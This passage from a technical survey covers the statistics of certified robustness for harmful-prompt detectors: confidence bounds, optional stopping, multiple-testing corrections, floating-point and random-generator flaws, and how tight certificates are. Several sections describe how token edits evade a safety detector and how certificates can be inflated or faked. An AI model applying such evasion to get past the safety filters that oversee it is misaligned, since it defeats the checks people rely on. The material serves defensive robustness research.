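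The bound can never fail when the true clean score is above $\delta^{1/n}$, and good detectors can have scores in this range. On images, the certified radius under Gaussian noise grows without limit as the clean score approaches 1. Voráček attributes the sudden drop at the end of published robustness curves to the bound's behavior in this range.

The remedy is the coin from the randomized test. Draw a number $W$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and count only the fraction $W$ of the probability of the observed count:

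$$\underline{p_A}=\inf\{p:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)>k]+W\,\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)=k]>\delta\}$$

This equals the ordinary bound for $k$ flagged copies at $W=1$ and for $k+1$ at $W=0$, and it lies between the two for other values of $W$. Voráček credits the idea to a 1950 paper by Stevens.

In the two-copy example, suppose the true clean score is 0.5. The detector flags both copies with probability 0.25, and when it does, the randomized bound exceeds 0.5 if $W$ is at most 0.2. The bound therefore fails with probability 0.25 × 0.2, or exactly 5%. Voráček proves that the failure probability is exactly $\delta$ for every clean score. He also uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to prove that no other valid interval excludes a value below the true score more often.

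For most detectors the gain is tiny, since it can never exceed the amount one more flagged copy would add to the bound. When 9,900 of 10,000 copies are flagged, that amount is about 0.0001. The gain is largest when the detector flags every copy, in which case the bound's average distance from 1 falls from $4.6/n$ to $3.6/n$ at $\delta=0.01$.

### Why nobody may draw twice

With the randomized bound, two people can report different radii from the same verdicts. Suppose a detector flags all 100,000 copies under masking with $\beta=0.25$. At the safety threshold, the ordinary bound certifies six tokens, while the randomized bound certifies seven if $W$ is below about 0.045 and six otherwise.

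If the detector flags every copy and $W$ is at most $\delta$, the test rejects every clean score, including 1. A program that then reports a bound of 1 would certify an unlimited radius under the uniform kernel. The guarantee still holds, because the 1% error allowance covers such draws, but an unlimited radius that depends on a lucky value of $W$ is weak evidence about a detector.

The guarantee fails if the operator redraws $W$ until the result looks good. For example, a detector with a true clean score of 0.99999 has about a 37% chance of flagging all of 100,000 copies. When that happens, an operator who keeps redrawing until $W$ falls below 0.01 will report a false bound of 1, so the error rate is about 37% instead of the 1% stated in the certificate.

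The ordinary bound has no $W$ to redraw, but the operator can still repeat the sampling and keep the best result. Doing this with ten independent runs can raise the error probability from 1% to 9.6%, and with 100 runs to 63%. A reader who sees only the final certificate cannot tell how many runs the operator made. An operator who plans several runs can avoid the problem by pooling all the copies into one count or by dividing $\delta$ among the runs.

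The ordinary bound seems the better choice for a published safety certificate, because the randomized bound usually gains little and adds one more random choice that outsiders must take on trust.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed sample size wastes effort on easy inputs. Voráček describes an operator who plans to test 100,000 copies and can see after ten that certification is hopeless. In the opposite case, 100,000 copies are slightly too few, but the operator has already used the whole error allowance and cannot test again.

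Recomputing the bound as copies come in and stopping as soon as it is high enough is called optional stopping, and it invalidates the ordinary bound. Suppose the true clean score is 0.2 and $\delta=0.05$. The probability that the bound is too high is 4% after two copies and 2.7% after four. Both are within the 5% limit, but the chance that at least one of the two bounds is too high is 5.3%. This chance keeps growing with more checks, and an operator who keeps checking forever will eventually get a bound that is too high.

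An operator can stop sampling hopeless prompts early and keep the original guarantee, as long as they certify the others only from the full planned sample. This is because abandoning a prompt cannot create a false certificate. Certifying a prompt before the full sample is drawn requires a different statistical method.

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) choose the target radius in advance and sample in stages. They stop if the first, small sample certifies the radius and otherwise draw a larger one. Each of the $s$ stages is allowed an error probability of $\delta/s$, so the total error probability is at most $\delta$. They report up to 55 times less sampling. Voráček, who describes stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, objects that splitting $\delta$ equally weakens the early stages and that an input too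 hard for the last stage can never be certified.

A confidence sequence removes the last stage. It gives an interval after every noisy copy, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the current interval at any time and stop sampling for any reason.

Voráček builds one such sequence from ordinary intervals by spending the error allowance unevenly. The operator computes a new interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and the interval at $2^j$ copies may fail with probability

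$$\frac{\delta}{j(j+1)}.$$

These allowances add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many looks, since $\frac12+\frac16+\frac1{12}+\dots=1$. Between looks, the last interval still applies. Spacing out the looks keeps the later intervals narrower, because computing an interval after every copy would use up the allowance faster.

Not fixing the sample size in advance loosens the bound by a modest amount for a safety certificate. At $2^{20}$ copies (about a million), the allowed error probability is $\delta/420$. If the detector has flagged every copy, the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ below 1, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ below 1 for a sample size fixed in advance. Both bounds give the same caps of four and seven tokens.

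### Betting against a clean score

The second kind of confidence sequence comes from an imaginary betting game. For each candidate clean score $p$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the detector's next verdict. A unit staked on "flagged" pays $1/p$ if the detector flags the copy, and a unit staked on "not flagged" pays $1/(1-p)$ if it does not. These odds are fair if $p$ is the true clean score.

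The gambler stakes a share $\hat q$ of the money on "flagged" and the rest on "not flagged". Each round therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by $\hat q/p$ or by $(1-\hat q)/(1-p)$. If $p$ is correct, the expected factor is

$$p\cdot\frac{\hat q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-\hat q}{1-p}=1,$$

so the gambler expects to gain nothing, whatever the choice of $\hat q$. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee that holds at all times: in a fair game that starts with one unit and allows no debt, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, the operator can rule out $p$ as soon as the gambler playing against it holds 100 units.

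The wealth is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed verdicts under the gambler's forecasts divided by their probability under $p$. If $p$ is wrong, good forecasts make the wealth grow quickly. After $H$ flags in $t$ copies, Voráček uses the forecast $\hat q=(H+\frac12)/(t+1)$, which is close to the observed share of flags but never 0 or 1, so one surprising verdict cannot reduce the wealth to zero. Because the forecasts do not depend on $p$, one pass through the verdicts is enough to test every candidate $p$.

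If the candidate is $p=0.5$ and the detector flags every copy, the gambler's first forecast is 0.5, so the first round leaves the wealth unchanged. The next three forecasts are 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875, which multiply the wealth by 1.5, 1.67 and 1.75. The gambler has 95 units after nine copies and 180 after ten, so the operator can rule out 0.5 at the tenth copy. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need seven copies.

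For token certificates, the number of copies needed depends heavily on the required clean score. At $\beta=0.1$ and the safety threshold, one changed token requires a clean score of about 0.90005. The betting method can confirm this after 70 flagged copies in a row, and a fixed plan could do it with 44. For three changed tokens, the numbers are about 10,300 and 4,825. The fixed plans need fewer copies, but they fail if the detector misses a single one, whereas the betting method can continue sampling after a miss.

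Voráček tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, under Gaussian noise. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image has a certified radius of 0.5, for one model and for a second that he trained the same way.

| Method | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Staged sampling | 1,976 | 4,150 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,665 |
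| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,206 |

Betting needed the fewest copies for both models, but its advantage over staged sampling fell from a factor of 3.7 to 1.9. At a radius of 1.25, the retrained model needed 2,266 copies with staged sampling and 1,665 with betting. The saving depends on the model and the radius, so these averages are a poor guide to how much a language-model detector would save.

### Work since 2024

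Later work on estimation has mostly concerned problems with more than two classes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the gap between the two leading classes directly, whereas the usual method bounds each class separately and splits the error allowance between them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified at a radius of 2.5 from 58.2% to 61.4%. The paper also reports 53.8% at every radius from 3 to 4.5, where the usual method certifies nothing. This looks implausible, because when every noisy copy is favourable, a joint bound can gain only by not splitting the allowance, which would raise the radius by a few percent. The method doesn't help a yes-or-no detector, which has only one probability to estimate.

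Reusing old samples is more promising for detectors that change often. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) start from a certified model and a slightly modified version, such as one with its weights stored at lower precision. They run the modified model on some of the same noisy copies and compute an upper bound $\zeta$ on the probability that the two models disagree. The modified model's clean score is then at least $\underline{p_A}-\zeta$, with a total error allowance equal to the sum of the two bounds' allowances.

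This saves work because a probability near 0 or 1 takes fewer samples to estimate than one near the middle. For an error of half a percentage point at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues need 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. Certification became up to 4.1 times faster. However, the method can reduce the radius for a detector with a high clean score. Ugare and colleagues found an average $\zeta$ of 0.009 for one image model. Subtracting that from a bound of 0.987 would reduce the masking radius at $\beta=0.25$ from three tokens to two.

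*RRISE* (2026) notes that early stopping, per-input budgets and sample reuse all still require noisy runs of the model at test time, and proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius instead. The estimated radius is guaranteed only if the surrogate's error is also bounded. *Double Down on Defense* and the latest certificates by Chen and colleagues still use a fixed number of copies and the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound.

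### When the noise is not what the proof assumes

All of these bounds assume that the copies are drawn independently from exactly the distribution $P$ and that the detector processes each copy separately. If either assumption is false, using more samples or a smaller $\delta$ does not help.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example of a classifier that violates the second condition by returning 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A detector could fail for the same reason if its output depends on earlier prompts or if its provider updates it between certification and use.

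Their main result is that rounding can invalidate a certificate. Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so adding Gaussian noise to a pixel value $a$ can produce only some of the numbers that the computer can represent. Suppose a classifier subtracts $a=210/255$ from its input, adds it back and outputs 1 if the result equals the original input. It outputs 1 practically always for noisy copies of $210/255$, but only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. From 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around $210/255$, although the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

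The binomial bound is correct in this example, but the assumed distributions are wrong. After rounding, $P$ and $Q$ overlap much less than two ideal Gaussians would. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the overlap can almost vanish. Voráček and Hein construct a classifier that receives certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could use such a construction to obtain false certificates on a known test set.

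They found no such failures in ordinary image classifiers, where their corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates at nearly the same speed. The corrected procedure works for inputs that take a limited set of values, such as pixels, and assumes only access to a fair coin. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that a search for rounding errors can find adversarial examples inside certified regions. It proposes using interval arithmetic to bound the rounding error.

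Masking or replacing tokens does not involve adding real numbers, so token noise avoids this problem. Methods that add Gaussian noise to token embeddings or to an accompanying image still have it.

Token noise still depends on a random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who can tamper with the generator used for Gaussian smoothing. By changing one bit in every 64, the attacker could make the certification procedure overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute.

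A biased generator could also make a text certificate false. Suppose a detector flags a request only when the word "poison" is visible, and the certificate assumes that 25% of tokens are masked ($\beta=0.25$). The true clean score is 0.75, and an attacker can reduce it to zero by replacing that word. If a faulty generator masks only 20% of tokens, the detector flags 80% of the sampled copies. Drawing more copies doesn't correct the error, because the confidence bound approaches 0.80 as the sample grows. The masking formula then guarantees a score of almost 0.05 after one edit, which is far above the safety threshold, even though the true score can be zero.

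## Multiple testing across inputs, classes and settings

A certificate at 99% confidence may be false 1% of the time, and papers usually issue more than one. Chen and colleagues certify 50 harmful prompts, so the expected number of false certificates can reach 0.5. If the operator draws fresh noise for each prompt, the errors are independent, and the chance of at least one false certificate can reach $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. If the errors are dependent, that chance can reach 50%.

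Chen and colleagues do not correct for multiple testing across the 50 prompts. Their main results cover four detectors and three kinds of noise, for a total of 600 certificates, with up to six expected errors.

The real number is probably much lower, since a bound that is slightly too high often leaves the radius unchanged.

The per-input guarantee is enough for an operator who chose one prompt in advance, but not for a reader who scans the results and picks out the largest radius. Suppose none of the 50 prompts really survives three edits, but all have clean scores just below the level that three edits require. There is up to a 39% chance that at least one of them gets a false three-edit certificate.

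### The Bonferroni correction and its price

To make all $m$ certificates hold at once with confidence $1-\delta$, the operator can apply the Bonferroni correction and compute each bound with an allowed error probability of $\delta/m$. The probability that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, $m\times\delta/m=\delta$, whether or not the errors are independent.

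For 50 prompts and $\delta=0.01$, each bound may fail with probability 0.0002. If the detector flags all one million copies, the bound falls from $1-4.6\times10^{-6}$ to about $1-8.5\times10^{-6}$. The next table shows how this affects the largest radius that masking can certify at the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

| Copies, all flagged | Distance of the bound from 1, per input | Distance from 1, all 50 at once | Largest radius, $\beta=0.1$ | Largest radius, $\beta=0.25$ |
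|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 2, unchanged | 3, unchanged |
| 10,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3, unchanged | 5, unchanged |
| 100,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | falls from 4 to 3 | 6, unchanged |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4, unchanged | 7, unchanged |

The correction usually doesn't change the radius here, because the radius is a whole number and changes only when the bound crosses a threshold. With a million copies and $\beta=0.25$, it would take more than about 34,000 prompts to lower the cap from seven to six.

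Larger sets of prompts also need relatively few extra copies, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Covering 50 prompts takes about 1.85 times as many copies as covering one, and covering 50,000 takes about 3.3 times as many.

Correcting for multiple tests has a larger effect on a detector that misses some copies and has a clean score near the required level. For three changed tokens at $\beta=0.1$, the correction lowers the number of allowed misses from two to zero with 10,000 copies, but only from about 880 to about 850 with a million.

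The correction weakens certificates most when samples are very small. For example, if a detector flags all of 20 copies under a majority vote with $\beta=0.9$, the per-input bound is 0.79, which is enough to certify robustness to three changed tokens. Correcting for 50 prompts lowers the bound to 0.65, which is enough for only one changed token.

### Holm's method

Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never certifies fewer prompts. It needs one fixed claim per prompt, such as "this prompt survives three changed tokens". For each claim, the operator computes a p-value, which here is the probability of at least as many flagged copies if the clean score were exactly at the required level. The operator then tests the claims in order from the smallest p-value to the largest. When $r$ claims remain, the next one passes if its p-value is at most $\delta/r$. The procedure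 stops at the first failure, and that claim and all later ones remain uncertified.

To see why this works, suppose $m_0$ of the claims are false. When the procedure first accepts a false claim, at least $m_0$ claims remain, so that claim's p-value is at most $\delta/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ false claims has a p-value this small is at most $m_0\times\delta/m_0=\delta$.

In the example with 10,000 copies, the p-value is 0.00007 with no misses, 0.00076 with one and 0.0040 with two. Suppose 40 of the 50 prompts have no misses, five have one and five have two. Bonferroni tests every prompt at 0.0002 and certifies 40. Holm also certifies the five prompts with one miss, because the level has risen to 0.001 by the time only ten claims remain. It stops at the prompts with two misses, because their p-value of 0.0040 is above the level of 0.002. Testing with only a per-input guarantee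 would certify all 50.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, compared the Bonferroni and Holm corrections on models that label every pixel of an image or every point of a 3D shape. Accuracy with Bonferroni was less than half a percentage point lower than with Holm in all settings but one, where it was 1.25 points lower. Fischer et al. attribute the small gap to clean scores that are mostly far from the cutoff, and they still recommend Holm because it takes almost no extra computing time.

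The usual practice is to report the largest certifiable radius for each prompt. Bonferroni works with this practice, but Holm doesn't because it needs a claim fixed in advance. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which certifies many outputs of one model together, generally uses Bonferroni but notes that Holm is strictly better for certificates that need only a test on a single label's probability.

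### Averages over a test set

Many papers report an average, which a few false certificates change only slightly. If the noise is independent across prompts, the chance of four or more false certificates among 50 is below 0.2%. In the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, no radius for the masking or uniform kernel can exceed four tokens, so three false certificates can raise the average by at most 3 × 4/50 = 0.24. They report an average of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector, so the true average is at least 1.78 with more than 99% confidence, without any correction to the individual bounds. This calculation fails if the program resets to the same random seed for every prompt, since the errors may then occur together.

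For classifiers, the usual average is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and robustly at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues call the share they measure "approximate" because some of the certificates behind it may be false. Their appendix gives a correction. If $Y$ of $m$ inputs get a correct label and a certificate at that radius, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ the true certified accuracy is at least

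$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{Y}{m}-\delta-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta(1-\delta)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

Only inputs that are not both truly robust and correctly labelled can contribute errors to $Y$, and each does so with probability at most $\delta$. The $\delta$ inside the brackets removes the expected share of such errors. The last two terms allow for more errors than expected. They come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent variables with small variance is likely to exceed its mean.

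For 500 photographs with $\delta=\rho=0.001$, the correction lowers a measured accuracy of 49% to 48%. Cohen and colleagues found the corrected and uncorrected curves almost indistinguishable and left the correction out of their main results. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) did the same. The correction is larger for a small set of prompts. If 45 of 50 prompts get a certificate and $\delta=\rho=0.01$, it lowers 90% to 82.5%, so at least 42 of the prompts are robust.

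The formula holds for one radius at a time, but counting the inputs whose bound on the clean score is too high extends it to a whole curve of accuracy against radius. This count is the same at every radius. If it is at most three, then at most three certificates are false at any radius, so the operator can subtract three from the number of certified inputs at every point on the curve.

So far the test set has been fixed, so the only randomness has come from the noise. A claim about prompts outside the test set has a second source of error, because another 50 prompts might have given a different result. If the 50 prompts are a random sample and 45 get a certificate, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of all such prompts that would get one is 75.8% at 99% confidence. Allowing for false certificates lowers this only to 75.6%. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the choice of prompts,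 so testing more prompts would tighten the bound, while drawing more noisy copies of each would hardly change it. The bound also applies only to the collection the prompts were sampled from, and an attacker can choose requests unlike any in it.

### Choosing a class and bounding it

A safety detector's certificate applies to the verdict "harmful", which the operator chooses before sampling. A classifier with several classes must first find the leading class, and using the same copies both to choose that class and to bound its score can double the error probability.

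Suppose two classes are tied, the operator draws eight copies, and the allowed error is 5%. The lower bound exceeds one half when a class gets at least seven votes. A class named in advance reaches seven votes with probability 9/256, or 3.5%, which is within the limit. If the operator instead tests whichever class leads, the probability doubles to 7.0%, which is over the limit, because either class could get the seven votes.

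Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing two separate samples. They guess the leading class from 100 copies and then compute its bound from 100,000 new ones. A wrong guess usually leads to an abstention, and it cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above $\delta$. But in Fischer and colleagues' tests on synthetic data with 100 outputs, wrong guesses from 100 copies were the main cause of needless abstentions. These abstentions nearly disappeared with 1,000 copies in each sample.

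Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine chooses the leading class and tests it on the same copies. It compares the votes for the leader and the runner-up in a two-sided test, which doubles the one-sided p-value to account for the choice. In the eight-copy example, the two-sided p-value is 7.0%, so the routine abstains. Hung and Fithian proved that the same test is valid for any number of classes.

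### Bounding many classes or outputs

To put upper bounds on the probabilities of the rival classes, the operator can either assign a single rival all the probability that remains after subtracting the top class's lower bound from 1, or bound all $c$ classes separately, each at error $\delta/c$. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods for certificates that a label stays among the $k$ most likely.

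An ordinary ten-class vote over 10,000 copies with Gaussian noise and $\delta=0.01$ shows the trade-off. If the leading class gets 6,000 votes and no other class gets more than 500, the single bound gives a radius of 0.22$\sigma$ and the ten separate bounds give 0.90$\sigma$. If the leading class gets 9,900 votes and one other class gets the remaining 100, the single bound gives 2.24$\sigma$ and the separate bounds give 2.21$\sigma$. Jia and colleagues also found, on photographs, that separate bounds were better at small radii and the single bound at large ones.

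Image segmentation requires far more tests because each pixel has its own label. The street scenes that Fischer and colleagues used have about 2.1 million pixels. If each label could be falsely certified with probability 0.001, an image could have about 2,100 false certificates. Treating the whole labelled image as one class would require only one test, but then one unstable pixel could prevent the rest from being certified.

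One method for certifying image segmentation sets a cutoff for every pixel's clean score, abstains on pixels that it can't show to be above the cutoff, and corrects for the number of pixels. The correction requires surprisingly few extra noisy copies of the image. For a cutoff of 0.75, a pixel whose label never changes needs 25 copies without the correction and 75 with it. All the pixels can share the same copies because Bonferroni and Holm don't require independent tests. On street scenes, the method certified correct labels for 88% of the pixels at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 6%, with an allowed error of 0.001 for each whole image.

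The number of copies limits the cutoff. With 300 copies, no pixel can pass a cutoff above about 0.93, even if all 300 labels agree. This explains the sudden drop in certified accuracy that Fischer and colleagues observed at cutoffs above 0.92. The later method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also tests all the pixels together with a Bonferroni correction.

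An operator who can accept a few errors may use a weaker guarantee. Testing each of $m$ claims at level $k\delta/m$ keeps the expected number of errors at or below $k\delta$, so the chance of $k$ or more errors is at most $\delta$. In synthetic tests by Fischer and colleagues, allowing a single error among a million outputs greatly increased how many they could certify. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false certificates among those issued, gives a still weaker guarantee, which they consider outside certified robustness.

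The same arithmetic applies to a moderation model that scores prompts in ten harm categories. If the claim covers all ten categories of one prompt, each bound needs an allowed error of $\delta/10$, and if it covers all ten for 50 prompts, each needs $\delta/500$.

### Settings chosen after seeing results

Some choices need no correction because one bound on the clean score serves all the options.

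| What varies | Does one bound on the clean score cover it? |
|---|---|
| The attack and the number of changed tokens | Yes |
| The threshold $\tau$ | Yes |
| The prompt | No |
| The class or harm category | No |
| The kernel or $\beta$ | No |
| The base classifier | No |

The threshold $\tau$, like the number of edits, enters the calculation only after sampling, so an operator can choose it after seeing the certificates without making any of them false. But a threshold chosen to give large radii may block more harmless prompts, and the operator needs separate prompts to measure how many.

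Changing the kernel or $\beta$ changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so each setting has its own clean score and needs its own bound. If the operator tries two kernels at three values of $\beta$ and reports the largest radius for a prompt, the chance of a false certificate can rise from 1% to almost 6%. Dividing $\delta$ by six corrects this, as long as the operator tried only six settings, including any that were dropped. The operator can instead choose the setting using other prompts or a separate set of copies, and then certify with new copies at the full $\delta$.

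No value of $\delta$ can correct for choosing a different $\beta$ for each prompt. The certificate applies to a detector that uses the same $\beta$ on the clean and the attacked text, but the operator sees only the attacked text and doesn't know which $\beta$ the clean text received. If the rule that picks $\beta$ depends on the prompt, the proof has to cover that rule too.

Readers can also select among settings without noticing. Cohen and colleagues summarize their ImageNet results using the best noise level for each radius. The 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 comes from a classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, and the 12% at radius 3 comes from one with $\sigma=1$. The second classifier has only 38% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so no single classifier in the list achieves both figures.

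### What to report

"99% confidence" can refer to several different claims. If 45 of 50 prompts get a certificate for three changed tokens at 99% confidence each, any of these statements could follow:

- For each prompt named in advance, the procedure has at most a 1% chance of issuing a false certificate.
- With 99% confidence, at least 42 of these 50 prompts survive three changed tokens.
- With 99% confidence, at least 75% of the prompts in the collection from which these 50 came at random survive three changed tokens.

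The operator cannot conclude with 99% confidence that all 45 certificates are correct. To support that claim, the operator would have to recompute the bounds with a correction for multiple testing, and some prompts might lose their certificates.

A paper should therefore state which claim it makes, the number of prompts, the number of copies and the error allowed for each bound. It should also state how many settings the operator tried and whether the operator chose the final one before drawing the copies used for certification. Publishing the number of flagged copies for each prompt would help even more, because anyone could then compute the simultaneous bounds without running the detector again.

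## What a tight bound does and does not say

Papers on randomized smoothing often describe their certificates as tight. For token noise, the certificates are black-box tight, which means that no method using only the clean score and the range of the base classifier's outputs can guarantee a higher score under attack. Such a bound can still be far below the score a real detector would have under attack.

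### The solver's answer is its own proof

For a given attacked input, the greedy knapsack algorithm returns the bound $p_{adv}$ and also constructs a function $h^*$ that reaches it:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h^*]=p_A,\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[h^*]=p_{adv},\qquad 0\le h^*\le 1.$$

Suppose another method uses the same information and guarantees an attacked score of $p_{adv}+0.01$. Its guarantee must hold for every base classifier with this clean score and output range, because they all give the method the same information. But $h^*$ is one of these classifiers, and its attacked score is only $p_{adv}$, so the guarantee is false. Chen and colleagues prove tightness with this argument. For a certificate that covers a whole radius, applying the argument to the attack with the lowest bound is enough.

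Scholten and colleagues describe $h^*$ as the least robust classifier among all those with the same clean score. The proof does not cover methods that use more information than that score. Even knowing that a detector answers only yes or no permits a slightly higher bound, as the 0-1 knapsack shows. Delattre and colleagues therefore call the knapsack bound the tightest obtainable *from the relaxation*, the step that replaces the real detector with an arbitrary function.

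### The true radius can be larger

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing bounds do not depend on the model's architecture. Two very different detectors with the same clean score therefore get the same certificate, even though one may be much more robust than the other.

For example, suppose a harmful request contains the words "poison", "lethal" and "dose", and a detector flags any noisy text that shows at least one of them. With masking at $\beta=0.25$, the request's clean score is $1-0.25^3$, or about 0.984. The attacker's best strategy is to replace these three words, one after another, with harmless ones.

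| Changed words | Certified lower bound | Detector's true lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The same tight bound can be exact at one threshold and badly pessimistic at another. Under majority vote, the certified radius is zero, although the detector withstands two changes. At the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the certified radius is two, which is exact because an attack with three changes succeeds.

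Lee and colleagues measured this pessimism on a real network, using images of handwritten digits with 784 black or white pixels. Each image has only 307,720 variants that differ in one or two pixels, few enough to check them all. At one changed pixel, the certificate covered 92.1% of the images, and the full search found 95.4% to be robust. At two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. So about two thirds of the images without a two-pixel certificate were correctly classified and robust, with no attack just outside their certified radius.

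### Two tight bounds for one model

Lee and colleagues also certified the same smoothed network with two tight methods, and the average radius was 3.46 pixels with one and 1.80 with the other.

The network's noise flips each black or white pixel with a fixed probability. Adding Gaussian noise to each pixel and rounding the result to black or white produces the same noise. The first method uses the discrete calculation for flipped pixels. The second uses the Gaussian formula and treats the rounding as an unknown part of the classifier, so it takes the minimum over all classifiers that can read the unrounded values. These include every classifier that sees only rounded pixels, so the minimum cannot be higher than the one the first method finds.

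Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the attacker turns one pixel from black (0) to white (1). At a clean score of 0.9, the Gaussian formula guarantees 0.61. After rounding, each pixel keeps its original value with probability 0.69, and the discrete calculation guarantees 0.78. The model and noise are the same in both cases, so the higher guarantee comes entirely from accounting for the rounding.

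### The worst-case classifier for masking noise

Under masking, Chen and colleagues write out the worst-case function explicitly. If the clean score is above $1-\beta^d$, it is

$$h^*(z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z \text{ shows an original token at a changed position}\\[4pt] \dfrac{p_A-(1-\beta^d)}{\beta^d} & \text{if } z \text{ masks all the changed positions}\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } z \text{ shows a replacement.}\end{cases}$$

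If the clean score is lower, the first value becomes $p_A/(1-\beta^d)$ and the other two are zero.

The function flags any copy that shows a token the attacker will change, so it depends on the attack. If the attacker changes "to" in "how to poison soup", the function flags every copy that shows "to" and passes every copy that shows its replacement, even if "poison" is visible. No sensible training would produce a detector like that. If the attacker changes "poison" instead, the same rule is a crude keyword filter, which is a much more plausible detector. The bound is exact for a detector that checks only for "poison".

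A single detector can be the worst case for every attack, despite this dependence on the attack. One example is a detector that stores the request and flags a noisy text if at least one token is visible and every visible token matches the stored request in its position. Its clean score is $1-\beta^N$. After any $d$ changes, it flags a noisy copy only if the noise hides every changed token and leaves at least one other token visible. This happens with probability $\beta^d-\beta^N$, which equals the bound for every attack of every size.

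Such a detector is a blocklist with some tolerance for missing words. A model trained on published lists of harmful prompts could behave partly like this on those prompts, so anyone testing on a public benchmark shouldn't assume that the worst case is absurd. A defender cannot rule it out by studying masked copies of the clean request more closely. Any detector could be altered to let through every text with a visible word that isn't in the request, and its verdicts on those copies would stay the same.

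The three-word detector shows how little such copies can add. With one critical word changed, the noise hides that position with probability 0.25, and the detector then flags the copy unless both other critical words are hidden too. These copies contribute 0.25 × 0.9375, or 0.234, which equals the certified bound. The rest of the true score of 0.938 comes from copies that show the replacement, which the noise around the clean text never produces.

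### Where the slack comes from

The distance between a certificate and the truth has several sources, and tightness rules out only one possible source, a wasteful calculation.

The largest loss usually comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every function with the same clean score as the real detector. For the three-word detector with one change, this lowers the guaranteed score from 0.938 to 0.234. The confidence bound lowers it by only a further 0.003 with 10,000 copies and 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small effect on the clean score itself. Under masking, its average lower bound rose from 0.948 with 10,000 copies to 0.951 with a million.

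A third source affects only classifiers with more than two classes, not yes-or-no safety detectors. Many procedures treat all the probability outside the leading class as if it belonged to a single rival, so they can reject a prediction that no attack could change, as in the earlier knapsack example. Lee and colleagues use this rule because treating the rivals separately requires estimating a probability for each one, which is statistically harder.

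The last source is the choice of noise. A bound is tight for one kernel at one noise level, and a different kernel or level may allow a much larger radius. Chen and colleagues varied both the masking rate and the number of times each harmful request was repeated. Masking 10% of the tokens gave a larger average radius than masking 25% for a single copy (1.82 against 1.44), but masking 25% gave the larger radius for five repetitions (6.84 against 3.88). The certificate was black-box tight in all four cases.

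### The Human Bound and the Bayesian Bound

Chen and colleagues define two ceilings to find out how much their certificates could still improve. Both depend on $K$, the smallest number of token positions whose information must be removed for a request to lose its unsafe meaning. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target to be unsafe, and each is one token, then $K=2$.

The *Human Bound* is $K-1$ because an attacker who changes $K$ tokens can make the request harmless, and a judge who goes by meaning would then no longer call it unsafe.

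The *Bayesian Bound* takes the noise into account. With probability $\beta^K$, the noise destroys all $K$ critical tokens. If the detector never flags such a copy and flags every other one, its clean score is

$$p_A = 1-\beta^K.$$

No detector that follows this rule about destroyed information can have a higher clean score. Substituting this value into the uniform-kernel certificate gives the largest radius the method could certify for that request at a given threshold and noise level.

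Chen and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, repeated one, two, three and five times, to test a detector based on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the averages for uniform noise at $\beta=0.25$ and the safety threshold.

| Repetitions | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Certified radius | Human minus Bayesian | Bayesian minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
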